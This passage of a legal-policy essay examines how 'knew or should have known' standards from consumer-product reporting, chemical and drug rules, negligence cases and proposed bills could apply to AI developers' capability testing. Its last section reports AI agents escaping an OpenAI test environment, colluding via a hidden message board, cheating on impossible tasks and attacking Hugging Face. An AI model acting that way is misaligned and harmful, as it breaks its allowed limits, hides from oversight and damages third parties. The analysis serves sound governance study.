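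A firm gains nothing by investigating slowly, because at the end of the ten days the CPSC presumes that the firm has considered everything a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found. The CPSC repeats this in its guidance for companies. The firm therefore has constructive knowledge of that information from a fixed date. The CPSC also treats a firm as knowing what it would have learned by using due care to check whether complaints and other claims were true.

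Civil penalties apply only to firms that break the act "knowingly", but the act defines the word to include what a reasonable person taking due care would have known in the circumstances. A company can therefore be penalised for failing to report a hazard that nobody in the company had recognised.

The due-care rule mostly concerns how a firm follows up on information it has already received, such as a complaint. Part 1115 also mentions information that a firm "reasonably should have obtained", but it does not prescribe a programme of tests.

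### Spectrum's coffee makers

The clearest example of these rules' effect is *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Applica, which Spectrum acquired in 2010, sold a Black & Decker coffee maker whose glass jug had a plastic handle. The handles broke, sometimes while people were pouring. The court treated Applica and Spectrum as one company.

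The first complaint arrived in November 2008. In March and April 2009, Applica's engineers examined two returned jugs and found similar fractures. The company told its Chinese manufacturer to scrap its remaining stock and make a stronger handle, but kept selling its own stock of the old jugs until December. It did not report the problem to the CPSC until 3 April 2012, after a customer had brought a class action.

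| Date | Complaints about handles | Complaints mentioning a burn or cut | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2009 | 16 | 2 | Engineers were about to examine the first returned jug |
| 31 May 2009 | 60 | 4 | The redesigned jugs were in stock |
| 30 June 2009 | 80 | 4 | The CPSC forwarded the one complaint it had |
| 1 January 2010 | 335 | 14 | The old jugs had just sold out |
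| 30 June 2010 | 714 | 35 | The duty to report was now beyond doubt, in the court's view |
| 1 January 2011 | 1,079 | 49 | The CPSC had forwarded eight complaints in all |
| 2 April 2012 | 1,620 | 69 | Spectrum reported the next day |

Spectrum argued that the injuries were minor. The court replied that the duty depends on awareness of a risk, and that Spectrum had never followed up the complaints to find out how bad the injuries were. Spectrum also argued that it did not have to report because the CPSC already knew. The act excuses a firm that knows the CPSC has been "adequately informed", but the court read this to mean that the CPSC must have the same material information as the firm. In June 2009 the CPSC knew of one broken handle, while Applica knew of 80.

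The court was less definite about when the duty arose. It thought Applica had enough evidence by May 2009, with 60 broken handles, four burns, two matching engineering reports and a redesign. But it accepted that a jury might disagree, and held only that no reasonable doubt remained by 30 June 2010. Spectrum later tried to hold the judge to the May 2009 date because the maximum penalty was much lower then, but the judge denied having fixed any date.

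*United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2017), a second ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, set the penalty for the delay. The judge charged $10 for each complaint received in the first half of 2009 and $75 for each in the second half. He then doubled the amount every six months, to $2,400 by 2012, because Spectrum's silence became less excusable as complaints mounted. The penalty totaled $821,675, about 5% of the maximum. Spectrum paid a further $1,115,000 for selling 641 of the coffee makers after the recall.

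Spectrum's fine for late reporting was mild for a delay of at least 21 months. It came to just over half of the company's profit on the coffee makers, which Spectrum put at about $1.48 million. The judge also ordered the company to improve its compliance systems. He found that one cause of the late reporting was that the engineers who understood the broken handles and the staff who received the complaints did not share what they knew, so the company treated a safety problem as a quality problem.

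Spectrum argued that the government had sued too late, more than five years after May 2009. The trial court held that a failure to report is a violation that continues until the firm reports or knows that the CPSC is adequately informed, because otherwise a firm could escape liability by staying silent for long enough. A federal appeals court upheld the government's claims in May 2019, according to Nilan Johnson's *7th Circuit Affirms CPSA Penalties Against Spectrum Brands, Inc*.

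Individuals can also face criminal charges. Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a judge in California sentenced two executives to prison for failing to report under section 15(b), the first such sentences. A jury had also convicted both of conspiring to obstruct the CPSC, so the case is a poor guide to what happens to an executive who honestly misjudges weak evidence.

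### A test that found nothing

In an older case, Mirama Enterprises sold between 30,000 and 40,000 juicers, and 23 customers complained that theirs had shattered, in some cases throwing out sharp metal. The company tested the juicers and could not reproduce the failure. It did not report the complaints until the CPSC, alerted by customers, asked about them.

The trial court found that Mirama had broken the reporting rule and imposed a $300,000 penalty. On appeal, the company argued that the government first had to prove that the juicers were defective. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc* (Kozinski, 2004), reasoning that information about a possible defect triggers the duty to report so that the CPSC can decide whether a real one exists. A firm can therefore break the law by failing to report a possible defect in a product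 that turns out to be safe.

Kozinski also rejected the argument that only the 23 broken juicers counted. A juicer that has exploded poses little further danger, and its failure matters as evidence about the thousands of identical ones still in people's kitchens. He added that companies would have no incentive to report alarming results from their own tests if the law counted only the units that customers had complained about.

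### Chemicals and drug labels

Section 8(e) of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act uses almost the same words for chemicals. A company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In its guidance, the EPA generally allows 30 calendar days and tells companies not to wait for a study to finish if the preliminary results already support that conclusion.

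Unlike the consumer rule, the chemical rule does not depend on a sale, because it covers companies that manufacture or process a chemical as well as those that distribute it. The EPA also tells companies to ignore a chemical's economic and social benefits when they judge whether its risk is substantial, while the CPSC lets a firm weigh a product's usefulness.

Under the labelling rule of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the maker of a prescription drug must add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association with the drug, even if causation has not been definitely established. The maker can usually strengthen a warning on the basis of new information before the FDA approves the change.

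| Rule | Evidence required | First action required | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products, section 15(b) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a hazard could exist | Report to the CPSC | 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation |
| Chemicals, section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a substantial risk | Report to the EPA | 30 calendar days |
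| Prescription drug labels | Reasonable evidence of a causal association | Add a warning to the label | As soon as the evidence exists |

### How well the comparison with AI holds

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that AI developers should document their safety work much more fully. Consumer products are not among its four industries, and it does not propose extending section 15(b) to AI models. Current law does not apply section 15(b) to them either, so the argument for extending it rests on analogy.

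The most obvious difference is that Section 15(b) applies to products a firm has already distributed, while a developer often tests a model weeks before release. A duty that began only at distribution would exclude some of the most useful warnings. As Kierans and colleagues point out, a model can do harm during development if someone steals it or it escapes control. The chemical rule is the better template here because a company comes under the duty just by making the substance.

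Consumer law also includes a test for defects, and a dangerous ability usually isn't one. The CPSC gives the example of a knife, which has to be sharp to be useful, even though the sharpness can injure people. A model that designs proteins well is likewise working as intended. The alternative test, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, fits better, but it still involves weighing usefulness against danger. A general-purpose model is useful to so many people that its developer could almost always argue that the risk was reasonable. An AI rule would do better to follow the EPA and leave benefits out of the decision to report. Benefits belong in the later decision about whether to restrict the model.

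With those two changes, the standard gives sensible results for some of the evidence that developers have published. A reasonable person could have concluded from Claude Opus 4's virology scores and the findings of Deloitte's specialists that the model had reached the novice threshold. Anthropic would then have had to report this, as it had already promised to do in its voluntary policy at the time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues probably would not have been reportable by itself if the threshold were a twofold uplift, because its data made an uplift that large unlikely, though they did not rule it out.

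The Mirama case is relevant when test results are mixed. OpenAI's cyber tests of GPT-5.3-Codex gave a warning, while some of Irregular's were reassuring. Under the reasoning in Mirama, the reassuring results would not have excused OpenAI from reporting the warning. OpenAI would have included them in the report for an official to weigh.

The short deadlines could work for AI developers even though good evaluations can be slow. The ten-day limit applies to the decision to report and does not require the firm to finish every study. The firm is presumed to know only what a diligent investigation could have found in that time. For an AI developer, that might include the results of a few days of better elicitation but not those of a two-month trial. Even the 24-hour deadline is realistic in a serious case. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra the day after reaching it.

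Using a company's precautions as evidence against it could discourage it from taking them. The Spectrum court counted Applica's redesign among the reasons the company should have reported. If courts treated stronger safeguards on a model the same way, a cautious developer would create evidence against itself each time it acted on a suspicion, and its lawyers might advise it to wait. The CPSC addresses this by making reports easy to file and not treating them as admissions, so a firm that fixes a problem can also disclose it safely. An AI rule would need the same protection, as well as the same confidentiality, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous.

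Drug labels are a poor guide to handling the misuse of AI models, because a warning depends on the reader wanting to avoid the harm, as patients and doctors do. A public warning that a model can help design a pathogen would mainly interest people who want to make one. Labels make more sense for unauthorised actions by a model, because customers who run it as an agent can restrict its access. OpenAI's correction to the Astra system card was similar to a label change.

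A report protects people only if someone acts on it. After a hearing, the CPSC can order a firm to repair, replace or refund a hazardous product, and it can ask a court to stop sales in the meantime. The American state AI laws create no comparable power to recall a model. Applica kept selling the old jugs for months after its engineers had examined the broken handles, which also shows the weakness of relying on a report alone. An AI developer should have to restrict the suspected ability while officials consider the report, particularly if the model is already in use.

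The standard also can't identify the exact day a developer must act. In Spectrum's case, the court thought the duty had arisen by one date, but was certain it had arisen only by a date 13 months later. This uncertainty didn't hurt the government's case, because Spectrum stayed silent for years. It would be a serious gap in AI, where Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 in about the same time. A regulator could narrow the gap by listing results, such as crossing an alert threshold, that count as reportable unless the developer shows otherwise, but developers would then have a reason to set their own alert thresholds high.

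The hardest problem is a developer that doesn't test its models for dangerous capabilities. When a coffee maker breaks, customers complain whether or not the manufacturer has tested it, but users don't report that a model could have helped them make a weapon. Most early evidence of dangerous capabilities comes from tests that someone chose to run, and the due-care rule in part 1115 has little effect until a first warning arrives. For AI, a reporting duty of this kind would need a separate duty to test, such as the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

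## "Knew or should have known" in negligence law

For decades, American courts have required manufacturers to test their products, even where no statute does. They do this through tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. The most general of these rules is negligence, which makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

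A developer that followed its own safety framework and did not know its model was dangerous can still be negligent if a reasonably careful developer would have found out. How courts will apply this to dangerous capabilities is uncertain. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about asbestos, tugboats and the like.

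### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues shows how they fit together. A company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that destroys millions of dollars' worth of property. He could not have done so without the model, or if the model had been properly safeguarded.

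The company owes a duty of care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including the owners of the damaged computers, who may never have used the model. It breached that duty if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The owners must also show that they suffered harm and that the breach caused it.

Knowledge affects duty, breach and causation, though it is not a separate element of negligence. The duty covers people the developer could foresee harming. Whether the developer breached it depends on the risks a reasonable developer would have recognised. A criminal's misuse can break the chain of causation if nobody could have foreseen it.

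Developers' publications make it harder for them to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. A company whose framework sets a threshold for biological weapons has thought of that danger. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that "foreseeability" is a flexible concept. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse because they thought such lawsuits were bad policy, and states could disagree about AI in the same way.

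A developer's actual knowledge still helps to prove a breach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother claims that her son's dependence on a chatbot led to his suicide. According to the AI policy organisation Fathom, the court let her negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks when they released it. A developer that released a model after an alarming evaluation would face a similar allegation, with its own test report as evidence.

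Of the elements of negligence, harm matters most when evidence is incomplete. If an evaluation suggests that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the developer carelessly releases it but nobody is hurt, there is normally no claim for damages. A government may be able to act sooner by other means, such as a public nuisance claim. Otherwise, a court decides only after an injury what the developer should have done, so the developer has to predict at release what a jury might later think.

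Even after an injury, causation can be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank password is stolen with an AI system's help and who never learns that AI was involved.

### What the law treats a developer as knowing

Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969. He knew that the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed that it dissolved in the lungs. The dust contained asbestos, which caused the diseases that killed him before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against six manufacturers for failing to warn him.

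None of the manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected the people who worked with them. The court held each one to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must therefore keep up with the science and is presumed to know its findings. It must also test its products rather than wait for others to warn of a danger, and the amount of research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved".

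The published evidence on asbestos was mixed, as AI evaluation results can be. Doctors had reported asbestosis in American insulation workers by 1934, and in 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories. But a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases and concluded that the work was relatively safe. Asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years to become diagnosable, and 95% of the workers in the survey had done the job for less than ten years. In 1965, a study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience.

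The 1945 survey was close to what AI evaluators call a false negative. An expert would have noticed that it examined workers too early to find most of the disease, and the survey itself cautioned that it did not give a full picture of long exposure. A court that applied the Borel standard to AI would probably expect a developer to read its own evaluations as an expert would. If a model scored badly because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, the developer should know that the score is weak evidence of safety.

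The court also accepted that a manufacturer may have to warn people about a very unlikely harm if it is serious enough. It relied on an earlier case in which a court held that the seller of a polio vaccine should have disclosed a roughly one-in-a-million chance of catching polio from it. This principle only partly applies to AI, because a warning lets users decide which risks to take, while the victims of a misused model are usually other people, who need safeguards more than warnings.

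The Fifth Circuit limited constructive knowledge, however, by confining the duty to warn to dangers that were reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable at the time of sale. A developer is therefore not at fault for missing an ability that no elicitation method available at release could have revealed. Developers should discover more as methods improve, so relying in 2026 on a test that was adequate in 2024 may be careless.

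A developer does not have a complete defence merely because its rivals test no better, as the Second Circuit's decision in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) shows. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. If the tugs had carried working radio receivers, their crews would have heard the weather forecast in time to shelter. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left crews to provide their own.

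In a passage that the economist Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand agreed that what most of an industry does is usually reasonable. But he wrote that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts have the final say on what care requires. Because some tug owners had thought radios necessary, he found the others "too slack".

By the same reasoning, a developer cannot excuse weak elicitation by pointing out that some rivals' frameworks make no commitment on elicitation. The argument is weaker for large trials with human participants. Hand noted that a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and still gave no clear answer. A court could reasonably expect every large developer to make a serious effort at elicitation without expecting each to run a trial like that.

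According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to meet industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and do the same when a company breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a developer ignored its own framework, a claimant could try to use that breach of California's SB 53 as evidence of negligence, although the developer would answer that SB 53 is about transparency. Complying with regulations usually isn't enough to avoid liability unless a legislature makes it so.

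### Wilful blindness

When a law requires actual knowledge of a fact, a defendant may have deliberately avoided learning it. The US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) sets out what a claimant must then prove. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a French competitor's deep fryer from a model sold abroad, which had no US patent markings. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that its fryer was a copy, and he did not find the competitor's patent. Under patent law, Pentalpha was liable for encouraging retailers to infringe the patent only if it knew that their sales infringed it.

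The Court held that wilful blindness can substitute for this knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha had done both. The Court rejected a looser test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. A person who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and one who should have known of it but did not is negligent.

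A developer that merely fails to test a model is therefore unlikely to be wilfully blind, particularly if it thinks the danger is improbable. The case for wilful blindness would be stronger if a company's biologists reported that a model could probably help novices make a pathogen, and the company then cancelled the planned trial to keep the result out of its records. The closest parallel to Pentalpha would be a company that commissioned an evaluation but withheld the tools or information the evaluators needed to find the dangerous capability.

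Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the person's reasons may affect how blameworthy it is. An AI developer, for example, might call off an experiment because it could produce a dangerous pathogen, and a court should not treat that decision like Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer.

In an ordinary negligence case, a claimant doesn't need to prove wilful blindness, because a careless failure to investigate is enough. Wilful blindness is more useful under laws that depend on what a company has actually found out. For example, California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer "discovers" it. A court might apply wilful blindness there, but a federal patent decision would not oblige it to.

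### The Hand formula

Hand returned to the meaning of reasonable care in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour, but the row broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, hit a tanker's propeller, began to leak and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had left 21 hours before the accident. If he had been aboard, he could have discovered the leak and called for help from nearby tugs that had pumps.

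Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Under Hand's test, a company must take a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand suggested the algebra only as a possible aid to understanding and put no figures into it. He held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the barge should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

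To apply the formula to an inconclusive evaluation, suppose a developer has good reason to think, before testing a model, that there is a 5% chance it has a dangerous ability. The developer's test misses the ability in 40% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Of 1,000 such models, 50 have the ability, and 20 of those pass the test. Of the 950 without it, 855 pass. So 20 of the 875 models that pass, or about 2.3%, have the ability.

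Suppose also that releasing a model with the ability but without safeguards carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss from releasing a model that has passed is 2.3% × 1% × $10 billion, or about $2.3 million. If a safeguard would remove the risk completely, the developer has a duty to adopt it if it costs $1 million but not if it costs $5 million.

| What the developer has learned | Chance that the model has the ability | Expected loss without safeguards | Is a $1 million safeguard owed? | Is a $5 million safeguard owed? |
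|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it ran no test | 5% | $5 million | Yes | Exactly break-even |
| The model passed | 2.3% | $2.3 million | Yes | No |
| The test detected the ability | 24% | $24 million | Yes | Yes |
| The model passed a better test, which misses only 10% | 0.6% | $0.6 million | No | No |

A pass on the weak test only about halves the original risk, so the developer still owes the cheaper safeguard. A pass on the better test would remove that duty. After a positive result on the weak test, the developer owes both safeguards, even though there is still a 76% chance that the model lacks the ability. Negligence law can therefore require action long before a danger is probable, if the possible harm is large enough.

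These answers assume that the safeguard removes all of the risk. If it removed only 40%, the $1 million safeguard would prevent about $0.9 million in expected harm after a pass. That is less than its cost, so the developer would have no duty to adopt it.

The same reasoning can show when a developer must run a test. Suppose the $5 million safeguard is the only one available. Without a test, the developer can either pay $5 million for the safeguard or accept $5 million in expected harm. With the original test, it needs the safeguard only for the 12.5% of models that the test flags, at an average cost of about $0.6 million. Capable models that pass still cause $2 million in expected harm, which brings the total to about $2.6 million. The test therefore saves about $2.4 million, and a reasonable developer would run it if it cost less than that. A developer that skipped a $500,000 test could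 not excuse itself by saying it had no evidence of danger.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can measure most of these figures for a real model. If the chance of disaster from a capable model were 3% instead of 1%, the expected loss after a pass would be about $6.9 million, and the developer would have to adopt the $5 million safeguard. Experts could easily disagree by that much. In its commentary on the Second Circuit decision, the legal publisher Justia calls the formula "somewhat misleading" because each of the three variables can be evaluated in many ways.

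The formula also gives a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm the same weight as a certain loss of $100 million, because their expected costs are equal. But a society might reasonably pay much more to avoid the catastrophe, especially if it would kill people or could not be undone. Putting a price on deaths is also contentious.

Safeguards also burden people other than the developer. A filter that blocks dangerous biology, for example, will block some legitimate research. If B includes only the developer's expenses, the formula will require too many safeguards.

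Finally, a company may not be able to pay for the harm it causes. A court cannot make a company with $2 billion pay $10 billion, so the threat of damages gives it only about a fifth of the incentive that the example assumes. Van der Merwe and colleagues make this point about major catastrophes and add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair.

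### The incentive not to test

If developers were liable only for dangers they actually knew about, testing would cost money and could only make a developer's legal position worse. A developer whose tests found a dangerous ability would have to add safeguards or risk paying damages, while one that ran no tests would owe nothing unless a court found it wilfully blind.

Holding developers to what they should have known removes much of the legal advantage of not testing, because a court can treat a developer that did not test its model as knowing what a reasonable test would have revealed. That is a strong reason to prefer the standard. But the claimant has to prove what the missing test would have shown, perhaps years later and for a model that the company has since withdrawn, whereas a claimant suing a developer that did test can simply produce the alarming result. Companies may therefore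 still feel safer running fewer tests and keeping thinner records.

In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of tort liability for general-purpose models. But he expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He calls liability by itself "in certain respects perverse" because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks. He thinks no change to the liability rules can fully solve this problem, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate properly.

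The other common objection is that courts are badly placed to judge an immature science. Fathom sympathises with a juror who has to decide whether a company chose reasonable evaluations ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. It argues that the technology will have changed so much by then that companies are unlikely to learn anything about reasonable care from the verdict. Most viable claims also settle before judgment, so there may be few verdicts.

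The objection is strongest when competent evaluators disagreed at the time, for example about how to interpret a small planning trial like Anthropic's. It is much weaker for gross failures, because a jury does not need to understand elicitation to see that a company tested nothing or ignored a warning from its own specialists. Under Borel, jurors are also supposed to judge, with help from expert witnesses, what an expert could have discovered when the company sold the product, not what everybody knows by the time of the trial.

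Ramakrishnan proposes a change that would partly spare juries this task. If a model's behavior was closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The proposal suits cases where a model hacks into bank accounts by itself while trying to make money for its user. It would probably help less where a model gave an ordinary-looking answer about virology to someone who concealed that they were researching weapons.

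### Whether strict liability is better

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan cites two scholars who favour this approach. Renee Henson would apply it to catastrophic harm from AI by treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes storing explosives in populated areas. Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability together with punitive damages.

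Strict liability is attractive because a court no longer has to decide what a developer knew or should have known. In the worked example, a developer that releases a model without the $5 million safeguard after the model passes its test is not negligent, so the victims bear the loss if disaster follows. A strictly liable developer would pay for that loss, so it would have a reason to improve its tests whenever doing so saved more in expected damages than it cost, including in ways no court would have thought to require.

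That is a good argument for strict liability when a developer can afford to pay for the harm. But strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so it does not solve the problem of catastrophes. It also leaves developers with a reason to keep quiet about dangerous capabilities, because a claimant still has to prove that the model caused the harm. A published report that a model can break into hardened browsers would help a claimant argue that the model was behind a particular attack.

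Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a general-purpose model helps many people who never pay its developer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might withhold a model that was good for society overall. Under negligence, courts consider those wider benefits when deciding whether a precaution was reasonable. The objection is persuasive for a model's general usefulness, but less so for detailed help with pathogens, which a developer can often restrict without giving up the rest of the model.

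Claimants would also struggle to persuade courts to impose strict liability without new legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that judges are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous, and typically decline to apply strict liability to a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control. A model that runs on the developer's own computers has not left its control in the way published weights have. Strict liability could therefore fall more heavily on a company that keeps its model where it can monitor it than on one that publishes the weights.

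Product liability law offers another route if courts decide that AI systems are products. Knowledge still matters in some claims, even though this liability is often called strict. The jury in Borel found the manufacturers strictly liable, but they only had to warn of dangers they could have foreseen. In the 1980s and 1990s, courts disagreed about whether a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the danger. The California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) refers to decisions that made such evidence irrelevant to strict liability. A shipyard electrician who blamed asbestos for his lung disease brought the Anderson case. According to Casebriefs' *anderson v owens corning fiberglass corp*, the court ruled that a manufacturer may use this evidence when the claim is for failure to warn.

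### The AI LEAD Act and other proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, combines negligence with strict liability. Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court, and a developer would be liable for harm from any of four failings:

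- careless design;
- careless instructions or warnings;
- a broken express promise about the product;
- a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous.

For a claim about warnings, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it "in light of then-existing scientific and technical knowledge". This is close to the Borel rule, and the wording protects developers from being judged by a jury on what was learned later. For a claim about careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk.

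The bill defines "design" to include testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A claimant could therefore argue that inadequate testing for dangerous capabilities was careless design. The developer could not respond that an ability wasn't part of the design because it was unintended.

The developer of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", whether or not it knew about the defect. The claimant's harm would still have to come from a reasonably foreseeable use or misuse. Because the bill does not define a defective condition, a developer could argue, as it could under consumer product rules, that a dangerous ability is not a defect.

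The bill would cover more kinds of harm than ordinary negligence usually does, including financial loss, damage to reputation and some emotional distress. A claim would still require harm, so a worrying evaluation alone would not support one. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. National Law Review says this could raise concerns about fairness and due process.

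The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026.

Other proposals are at an even earlier stage. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were debating a separate "duty of care". Under that proposal, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products.

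Such a duty would fill the largest gap in negligence law, because an official could challenge a developer's response to an inconclusive test before the model hurt anyone, without an injured person having to sue. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and it said the measure was unlikely to become law, partly because President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate. The negotiators were also considering a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

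The headline of an earlier report by Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes a duty to mitigate "known" risks. If a final bill limited the duty to risks a developer actually knew about, and did not separately require testing, it would give developers a new reason not to look for risks.

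## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous, and of having "ignored or missed" signs that the models had escaped from its test environment. Part of the case may depend on whether OpenAI saw those signs and ignored them or never noticed them.

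### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks in February, and it gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The other model did most of the damage. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI describes it as an internal research model of about the same scale, never intended for release, which the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. (An agent is a model that runs with tools and takes a series of actions by itself.)

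In July OpenAI was testing both models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products switched off. That was reasonable, because a low score with the filters on might have shown only that the filters worked. But with the filters off, the test environment was the main barrier between the agents and other people's computers, and OpenAI had received several signs that this barrier was weak.

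| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet in ways OpenAI had forbidden | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert during a hacking evaluation | Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
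| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations after repairs | The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI had not detected the attack |
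| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation | Staff saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

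The entries for 27 June and 5 July are the most damaging to OpenAI. On 27 June, its responders saw that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but the run continued. On 5 July, they found that the service was thoroughly compromised, took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed the next day.

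OpenAI's best defence is that it had repaired the flaw it found, and the agents then escaped through a separate one that nobody had known about. This would help if California had to prove that OpenAI knew of the particular flaw. However, the agents had already discovered one unknown flaw in the service, so a careful company would have expected them to look for another.

The repairs also left in place one of the agents' reasons for trying to get out. Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve as intended, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. After the attack, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Removing those tasks would have taken little effort, though OpenAI would first have had to identify them.

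Better monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI had mainly watched its models' written reasoning when staff used them for coding, and had paid less attention to research workloads. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The extra computing, which OpenAI later put at about 20%, is substantial but not obviously too much for a test of hacking ability with the usual filters off. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

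### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an external process ended the runs, but they could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

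Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's enquiry the next day is fairly good evidence that the staff who made it did not know the attacker was their own company.

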